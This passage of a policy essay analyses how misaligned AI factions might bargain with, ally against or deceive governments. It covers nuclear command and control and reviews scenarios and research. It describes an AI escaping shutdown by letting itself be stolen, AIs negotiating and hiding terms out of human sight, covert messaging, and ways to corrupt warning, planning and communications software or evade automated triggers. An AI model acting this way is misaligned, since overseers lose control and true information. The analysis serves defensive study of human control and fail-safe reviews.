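Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely between AIs and people. An AI's test scores do not translate into a chance of winning a war, there has been no earlier war between AIs and humans to learn from, and people may underrate software they regard as a tool. Each side would also have an incentive to bluff. Two AI factions would face some of the same uncertainty, but they might measure each other better than humans could measure either of them. If so, they would find it easier to settle with each other than with a government.

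Changes in power can cause a war even when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose A and B have equal chances of winning today, but next month A will finish training a model that raises its chance to 0.8. A could then expect 0.8 × 80 = 64 from war, so it would accept nothing less, and B could get at most 36. B can expect 40 from attacking today. B would accept an even split if it trusted A to honour it next month, but nobody could make A do so.

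Goldstein expects AI capabilities to grow quickly and sometimes in jumps, particularly if AI systems improve themselves. He cites work by the political scientist James Fearon suggesting that rational parties may still be able to avoid war if power shifts gradually. In the example, B would still settle if A's chance were only going to rise to 0.6, because B could then get up to 52.

Humans would be in B's position towards both factions. Their weapons would become less useful as a faction spread out its machines, shielded them and built robots to repair them, so a government would get the best terms early in a conflict. The government would also be tempted to strike early, and a faction that expected this might attack first. If humans helped A win, A would stop needing them just when it was due to keep its side of the deal.

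Some concessions themselves change the balance of power. Goldstein's example is the Golan Heights, high ground that Israel captured in 1967 and that gives whoever holds it a military advantage. He thinks bargains over an AI's right to improve itself, or over a switch that lets people turn it off, would also change the balance of power. A nuclear handover is an extreme case. The two sides could take turns making smaller concessions, such as a restored hospital network for another week without strikes, so that neither would gain much by cheating at any single step.

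Even a war that both sides wanted to limit might become total. Goldstein gives each side a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is therefore the best choice only for a side that expects the other to do the same. Human enemies have relied on conspicuous limits, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. An AI faction has no civilians that humans could spare in return for it sparing theirs, and its data centres may be inside human cities.

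Goldstein mentions the "price list" that the physicist Leo Szilard proposed publishing in 1955. A government could match each human city to a group of data centres and announce that it would destroy those data centres if a faction destroyed the city. The list would make the limits clear, but a faction could move its copies out of the listed data centres before attacking.

### Whether the factions would side with each other

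The factions might also combine against humans instead of bidding for their help. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* is an online essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking. It gives several ways in which such systems could cooperate although they had no loyalty to each other:

- Very capable AIs might reason so similarly that each could predict the others' choices, and keep to a common plan without discussing it.
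- They might inspect one another's code and build a joint successor with a weighted mix of all their goals. Humans could not join in, because they could not check what the successor valued.
- They might hide messages to one another in ordinary text or computer code.

The essay's main argument does not depend on superhuman abilities. It is that powerful rivals talk to each other more often than to a weaker third party, and understand each other better. The essay gives the example of a tribe that tries to play two colonising nations against each other. The colonisers meet many times between the tribe's meetings with one side, discover the tribe's plan, and make each other better offers than the tribe could. Although they hate each other more than they hate the tribe, they divide its land between them.

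A reader replied that misaligned AIs would have no natural loyalty to each other either. In the reader's view, AIs whose goals partly matched human ones would unite around human interests, and the misaligned ones would form a rival coalition out of necessity, as Germany and Japan did in the Second World War.

The first example gives a further reason to expect factions to seek human partners. If both factions agree to ignore humans, each can expect 50, but A could raise this to nearly 60 by secretly giving humans a little in exchange for their help. The agreement would hold only if each faction could detect such a deal or trust the other not to make one. Human partners could also supply electricity, repair workers, territory and armies. If only humans can release nuclear weapons, no AI ally could supply these weapons.

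The essay's stronger arguments depend on AIs being able to prove what they value, which factions fighting in the next few years might not be able to do. Its argument that AIs can talk faster is more persuasive, but it shows only that the factions would reach agreements quickly, not that they would keep them. If they are already at war, whatever has kept them from settling might also keep them from planning together against humans. That obstacle could disappear at any time, though, perhaps after they find one new way to check each other's code, and a government would probably learn of the peace after it was made.

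The tribe in the essay also had little to threaten with. Humans with nuclear weapons could destroy some of what both colonisers wanted, so leaving them out of the talks would be risky. That would give them leverage over both factions together, but it would rest on a threat that the factions might doubt anyone would carry out.

Each AI faction might work with the governments that needed it most, so the sides need not be AIs against people. Nuclear-armed states could end up in opposing coalitions, and their weapons would then mainly deter one another.

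### A settlement that left most governments out

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the AIs cooperate with each other and find human partners. Agent-4 expects its American developer to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. In China the copy meets Deep-1, which is also misaligned, and the two combine in something like a corporate merger, with hundreds of thousands of copies working together throughout a Chinese AI company. Each would betray the other if it could seize power alone, but neither can, so the alliance continues after Deep-1 becomes Deep-2. Agent-4 then looks for governments to run it because they have most of the computing power.

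After giving up on starting a large enough war, the two AIs contact Elara-3, the American AI, without any human listening. They can threaten it with conventional and biological weapons, but still have no access to any country's nuclear command system. The three AIs agree to leave Earth to Elara-3 and divide the rest of space:

| AI | Share of space | On whose behalf |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-2 | 50% | Its own |
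| Agent-4 | 25% | Its own |
| Elara-3 | 25% | The United States and its allies |

Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government.

The AIs then face the commitment problem Goldstein describes, because Elara-3 might soon become strong enough to ignore the deal, and the other two might develop decisive weapons. The AIs persuade governments to sign an AI arms control treaty, which shuts down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and cuts the fast connections between the remaining chips. Over the following year they build a new AI, Consensus-1, to run on most of the world's chips. Governments believe it enforces the treaty, but it also enforces the division of space.

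Elara-3 tells the White House about the whole deal, because in the story it is honest with its developers. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their governments only about the treaty. China's leaders have nuclear weapons throughout the negotiation, but they don't know there is anything for them to negotiate, and they later lose power.

The scenario's author says he is more optimistic about making AI loyal than his colleagues are. He tried two other endings, one without Consensus-1 and one in which it served the interests of many countries, and both ran into problems. A different author might have had China's leaders discover the talks and use their arsenal to demand a share.

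Even without the rest of the plot, a government could plausibly be unaware that AI factions were negotiating, because it may depend on one of them to tell it. It could not then bargain with its help or its restraint. It could reduce this risk by announcing its terms to every faction before a war began, while its officials could still write and send the announcement without help from an AI.

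## Keeping automation from taking the weapons out of human hands

Announcing terms to the AI factions early would help a government only if its officials could later judge a crisis, choose a response and send an order without relying on software that a faction might control. Armed forces have good reasons to use more software for this work, because AI can process far more sensor data than people can, and a president may have only minutes to respond to a missile warning.

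Automation could cost people their leverage in three ways:

- An AI shapes what leaders believe. The president still decides and the crews still turn their keys, but a faction has chosen the facts in front of them.
- An AI seizes or blocks release. If it can launch the weapons, it has a nuclear force of its own. If it can only stop a launch, people have nothing left to threaten with, and may not find out until they try.
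- Other parties can no longer tell who is in control. If faction A suspects that faction B has broken into China's command system, A has no reason to pay China's leaders for a promise that B could break. It also has a reason to attack the missiles, even if its suspicion is wrong.

A rule that a human must give the final order protects against an AI that launches by itself. It does not help a president who has received false information, and outsiders cannot see whether anyone follows it.

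### How far the armed forces have gone

Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, found no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems or its formal decision procedures. Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, was more worried about the systems around them. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and a much larger number of conventional sensors and networks feed information into them or could do so. He considered it almost certain that AI would enter these conventional systems.

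Scharre and Depp reported in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026) that nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continued in some areas, such as NC3 cybersecurity, but the department was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association quotes the commander of US Strategic Command as saying in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission because they help it interpret vast streams of data. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks, AI is already moving into the intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support that surround nuclear weapons (*AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews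 Are Critical*, September 2026).

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as part of the nuclear system. A program that summarises satellite images is not part of the launch chain, but its summary may reach the president. NTI is campaigning for new safety reviews, so it has a reason to stress the urgency. All these accounts are consistent with AI spreading through the systems that inform nuclear decisions while remaining almost absent from the steps that carry them out. The accounts are mostly about the United States, and outsiders know much less about Russia and China.

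### Warning and analysis

American early-warning systems already detect and track possible missile launches semi-automatically, and human operators interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways AI could improve these systems. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or flag readings that suggest a broken sensor. A program that flags such readings might have caught the faulty chip behind the false alarms of 1980.

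In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) thinks faster analysis could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. More time would also make people harder to deceive, because they could phone a radar station or another government to check.

But Messmer warns that there is little data from real nuclear crises to train a system on, and a model trained on other situations could misread a nuclear crisis. People also cannot easily trace how neural networks, the most capable models, find patterns. The Soviet officer who doubted the 1983 alarm reasoned that nobody would start a war with five missiles. A program trained only to recognise launches would not make that inference.

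The larger danger to human leverage comes from merging data from different sensors. In 1979 and 1983, people could check a false alarm against radars that showed nothing. According to Agahi, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine information from satellites, radar and other sources and find connections that analysts might miss. That could expose a clumsy forgery. But if officers came to see only the combined picture, a faction could deceive them by corrupting the program that merges the data, without having to fake satellite and radar data separately.

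An AI faction could bias a computer program's analysis without breaking into it, by controlling some of the data it uses. For example, the faction might place false reports where an intelligence service was likely to collect them. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how selective data biased VRYAN, a Soviet program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it data that tended to confirm their suspicions, and its results contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet forces raised their readiness during a NATO exercise.

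People also tend to trust machines too much, especially when tired or short of time, which researchers call automation bias. Shanahan adds that leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they are reading. An analyst might use a chatbot to summarise reports on an ordinary military matter, and the summary might then be included in a nuclear briefing that doesn't mention the chatbot. Such summaries seem the easiest way for a faction to influence a nuclear decision today, because they require no access to a nuclear system.

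### Planning and targeting

Few of the president's prepared strike options are likely to suit a conflict with an AI faction. A government might have only hours to identify the right data centre, choose a warhead and estimate the fallout. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, counts operational planning among the tasks that AI could make more efficient, and Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, makes the case for AI decision support when a president has only minutes to decide. Automation could add to human leverage in this way, since a government that can quickly produce a limited plan has more to threaten with than one whose plans all assume a war with Russia or China.

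A compromised planning program could leave the strike that a faction most feared off the president's list of options, or exaggerate how many people that strike would kill. The president would still make the final choice, but only among options that suited the faction. A second team of planners, working from separate data and without the program, could catch this if both teams had time to finish.

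Targeting raises a similar problem. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up, described how data on a target normally passes from a sensor through a series of people to a weapon. It expected AI to automate some of the intermediate stages. Each person automation removes is one fewer who might notice a mistake.

Conventional wars already provide warnings about relying on automation. According to Agahi, American forces used AI in the 2026 war with Iran to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, which made targeting much faster. She warns against acting on assessments without checking the intelligence behind them, citing a strike on an elementary school in Minab that killed more than 150 people. Messmer mentions Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying targets, which reportedly made many errors and left its operators too little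 time to check its recommendations, so their approval was a weak safeguard.

A faction could use nuclear targeting software against its rival. If a program working for faction B labelled one of faction A's data centres as B's, a government that wanted to punish B would destroy A's machines instead. The missile crews could not correct the error because they receive an order without the reasons for it.

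### Communications

The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) aims to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed forces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that AI is central to the strategy's "make sense" function, in which software sorts and analyses incoming information. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) with the rest of this network. A later version extends the network to American allies.

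Such a network could help people keep control of their weapons. If one link failed, an order might travel by another, and AI could notice an intruder sooner than a human operator. But a common network also gives a faction more places to enter. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that AI can improve cybersecurity but is also a potent tool for undermining it, and that it could pose new threats to command and control. Schwartz and Horowitz add that an air gap does not guarantee security, since the Stuxnet worm got into an Iranian nuclear site whose computers had no internet connection.

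Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran war games with officers, officials and academics from around the world. Many players who could exploit a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. An AI faction without warheads might therefore cause a nuclear war by giving one government a way into another's command system.

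To stop an intruder, defensive software may need permission to isolate computers and block messages, and a faction that took over the software would have the same permission. It could then delay a launch order without knowing any codes. Shanahan thinks it will be much harder to enforce limits on AI agents than to direct them to particular tasks. A government could reduce the danger by letting the software raise alarms but having only a person cut links, though it would then respond more slowly to a real attack.

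### Launch

No nuclear-armed state is known to let AI give a launch order, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* predicts that none is likely to. China's system, for example, reserves the decision for one man, and such a leader has little reason to share it with a machine. The article expects AI to make war more likely through arms races, miscalculation and the speed of machines.

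Direct control of the weapons would matter most to an AI faction. NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that automated retaliatory launch is highly risky and that governments should avoid it. It takes a similar view of fully autonomous nuclear-armed vehicles, because current software cannot reliably identify objects, plan a route without satellite navigation or resist cyberattack. Either system would require people to give a computer everything it needed to use a weapon, including access to the codes that crews now receive only with a genuine order.

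### The argument for automatic retaliation

Automation could also make human threats more believable. If a machine would carry out a nuclear strike without asking the president, his reluctance to black out his own cities would no longer matter.

The nearest thing to such a machine was the Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, it treated the leaders as dead and transferred launch authority to a junior official in a protected bunker.

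Perimeter was therefore only semi-automatic and left the last step to a person. Its main purpose was to ensure retaliation even if an enemy killed the leaders first. A leader who trusted such a system would also have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, because waiting would no longer mean losing the chance to respond.

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin suggested in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States might need its own automated response system, based on AI. As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the argument, hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones are reducing the time available to respond, so an attack might destroy the command system before the president could act.

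Critics reply that early-warning systems have produced false alarms, and that a machine would have acted on some of them. Software can fail in ways its makers did not foresee, as it did in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. It can also fail too quickly for anyone to step in. In 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes, and although the market recovered, a mistaken nuclear strike could not be undone.

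The participants in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* doubt that the United States has the problem Lowther and McGiffin want to solve. They argue that it does not need an automated nuclear chain of command, although they think Russia does. American submarines already make retaliation likely, but they still need an order, so the case for automation is stronger if one expects communications to fail before the order reaches them.

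### Testing whether automatic threats work

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more persuasive. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and warned NATO not to attack its forces with missiles or strike aircraft. The first warning did not mention nuclear weapons. Participants then read a version in which President Putin threatened a nuclear strike, either keeping the decision for himself or having an AI system launch automatically.

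In the first study, 800 members of the public put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automatic than when Putin would decide. They also put the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher. One in five strongly opposed crossing Russia's line if the threat was automatic, compared with about one in nine if it was not.

A second study, with about 1,060 people, removed some strong wording, such as the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Participants still found the automatic threat more believable, but its effect on their willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

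In the third study, 117 British members of parliament saw both versions. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent either way and saw no significant difference in the risk of an accident. Even so, they were about 9 points less likely to support crossing Russia's line when the threat was automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain about a machine nobody could bargain with. The researchers do not recommend automatic launch and warn that states might be tempted by it.

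These results show a modest and uneven advantage with human targets. An AI faction might react differently because it might find a program easier to understand than a president. It could look for the program's weaknesses, build a copy and test thousands of ways to avoid triggering it.

The earlier worked example shows how that could reverse the advantage. There, a 50 per cent chance of a strike that would remove 40 per cent of an AI's prospects cut the value of its bid from 0.30 to 0.24. Suppose an automatic system raises the chance of a strike to 90 per cent:

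0.30 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.192

The threat is now clearly stronger. But suppose the AI also thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of taking over the system and turning the strike on its rival, which would raise the value of its bid by half, to 0.45. The bid is then worth:

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.192 = 0.2694

This is more than 0.24, so the automatic threat deters the AI less than the human one did. With these invented numbers, automation weakens the threat whenever the AI thinks it has more than about a 19 per cent chance of taking over the system. A government could not know the AI's estimate, and it would be unwise to assume it was small.

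A rival faction makes automation more dangerous even if nobody can break into the system. If a machine would strike faction A's data centres whenever the national grid failed, rival faction B could shut down the grid to trigger a strike on A. Investigators might work out who was responsible, but the machine would strike without waiting for their findings. The government would also have to reveal enough about the trigger for A to believe the threat, and B would learn the same details.

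A government could make its threats more believable while keeping nuclear weapons under human control. It could automate a mild response, such as cutting power to listed data centres, and leave nuclear strikes to people. A mistaken shutdown would still do harm, but someone could restore the power. The government could also copy the part of Perimeter that passed authority to an officer in a bunker, so that killing or isolating the president would not prevent a response. More people would then be able to order a launch, which would increase the danger of an unauthorised one. The threat would remain less certain than an automated one, but a faction could not gain control of nuclear weapons by breaking into a computer.

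### What governments have promised

The clearest law is Section 1638 of the American defence act for fiscal 2025, available in the AGORA database of AI laws as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. It makes it US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", and it names three: the working of the weapons, the checking of messages from commanders, and the principle that carrying out a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". "Positive" most naturally means that a person has to do something for a launch to happen, so a system that fired unless somebody objected would not meet the requirement.

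The protection for messages helps against a faction that tries to forge an order. But the law requires human action only when the armed forces execute a decision, not in the warning and advice that lead to it. If a false AI assessment persuaded the president to order a launch and the crews then turned their keys, everyone would have complied with the law. Section 1638 contains no penalty, inspection or reporting duty, and it does not define how much AI is too much. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications.

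In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first time China had publicly agreed with the United States on this, and Scharre and Depp call it a valuable first step. The agreement is not binding, and it covers only the decision to use the weapons. Other attempts have achieved less. Shanahan notes that a draft of the US State Department's declaration on military AI included a commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, but the final version does not mention them.

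The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, lists statements by seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea.

| Country | What it has said | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human will stay in the loop for informing and executing the president's decisions (May 2026) | How much of the informing AI may do |
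| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play a decisive role, under strict oversight by top leaders (2026) | Which steps people must carry out; Russia opposes using terms such as "meaningful human control" in agreements |
| China | People take ultimate responsibility, and "relevant weapons systems" stay under human control (November 2025) | Which weapons are relevant |
| United Kingdom | Human political control will continue, whatever use it makes of AI in strategic systems (2022) | What AI may do within those systems |
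| France | Humans will control all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use (2022) | How this applies to AI, which the text does not mention |
| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons will remain under human control (February 2026) | Warning and analysis |
| Pakistan | It supports human control over decisions on nuclear use and urges others to endorse it | Its own procedures |

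The American statement of May 2026 covers more than Section 1638, because it mentions informing the president as well as carrying out his orders. It could still mean only that some person is involved somewhere. The Pentagon distinguishes a human "in the loop", who must select and authorise a target, from a human "on the loop", who can only step in to stop the machine. Other governments have not adopted this distinction, and *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) finds no shared meaning for such terms.

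SIPRI (2026) notes that China has not supported the norms from the international summits on responsible military AI, and that its 2025 wording is broader than an explicit promise about nuclear weapons. China may have wanted a phrase that covered all weapons, but the Biden-Xi statement is still its most specific commitment.

### Turning a principle into an agreement

The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes more detailed proposals that two experts from a long-running US-Chinese dialogue published in September 2026. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or its most important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wanted explicit red lines to prevent AI from deciding to use nuclear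 weapons or attacking nuclear command systems on its own. He also called for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents.

A misaligned AI would not obey these rules, but they could still help a government work out what was happening. If both states had credibly given up autonomous attacks on command systems, a government that suffered one would be less likely to blame the other state. A hotline would let Beijing tell Washington that an AI faction had escaped before Washington retaliated against China.

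That depends on someone answering the phone. The newspaper quotes Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who notes that Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in 2023. She says Chinese officials may need days or longer to agree on a response. A conflict between AI factions might be over by then, but officials could agree in advance on a short message that a duty officer could send without further permission.

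Neither government had endorsed the proposals when they appeared. After Trump and Xi met later that month, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a new dialogue on advanced AI, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The channel resembles Jiang's hotline, but it does not commit either country to his red lines. According to the summary of *AI and Nuclear Command* (Arms Control Today, 1 November 2026), human control is still a broad political principle that agreements have yet to turn into working safeguards.

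Verification may be the hardest part. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that countries may be unable to confirm that humans control other countries' weapons. No government will let a rival read its command software. Outsiders can check physical arrangements more easily. If a country stored its warheads apart from its missiles, others could watch the roads between them by satellite, and both foreign governments and AI factions would have some reason to believe that no computer could launch the weapons. China's move towards loaded silos will make its promises about human control harder to check.

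Governments could also reduce their need to make nuclear decisions quickly. A president who did not have to launch before enemy warheads landed would have less need for software that works faster than human advisers. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* urges governments to move away from plans for prompt nuclear counterattack, report regularly on their use of AI tools in nuclear operations, and allow independent audits.

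### Fail-safe reviews and signs of nominal control

Each government can examine its own system without waiting for an agreement. A *fail-safe review* is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of how well nuclear weapons and related systems are protected against accidental or unauthorised use. NTI wants all nuclear-armed states to carry out new reviews that take AI into account.

Earlier reviews could assume that equipment mostly behaved as its designers intended, that engineers could test it adequately and that people made the important judgements. NTI thinks all three assumptions may now be false. The reviewers would also need to understand both nuclear operations and advanced AI, but most developers of advanced AI do not understand nuclear operations and many nuclear officials do not understand advanced AI. For a government worried about AI factions, the review should include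 an exercise in which a team plays a hostile AI that already controls some of the software.

Such a review would have to detect *nominal* human control, in which people still give the orders but could no longer give any others. The following signs would help:

- Decision time. Staff cannot check an AI assessment in the minutes before a leader has to act on it. The person who approves it is then little more than a signature.
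- Independent data. Officers see only a combined picture and cannot call up the separate satellite and radar readings, or reach the people who run the sensors.
- Unmarked sources. Briefings do not show which parts came from AI. Shanahan wants leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to assessments behind nuclear options.
- Ability to refuse. Nobody has rejected the software's advice for a long time. That could mean that the advice is excellent, so examiners should plant errors during exercises and see who notices. They should also ask what happened to the last person who disagreed.
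- Default actions. The system proceeds unless somebody stops it.
- Control of updates. A supplier, or an AI agent, can change the software without an officer's approval, or nobody can restore an earlier version quickly.
- Skills without AI. Planners and crews no longer practise with the AI switched off, from the first warning to the launch order, or they do so and cannot finish in time. A government in that position has already lost the option of disconnecting the software when it suspects that a faction is inside.
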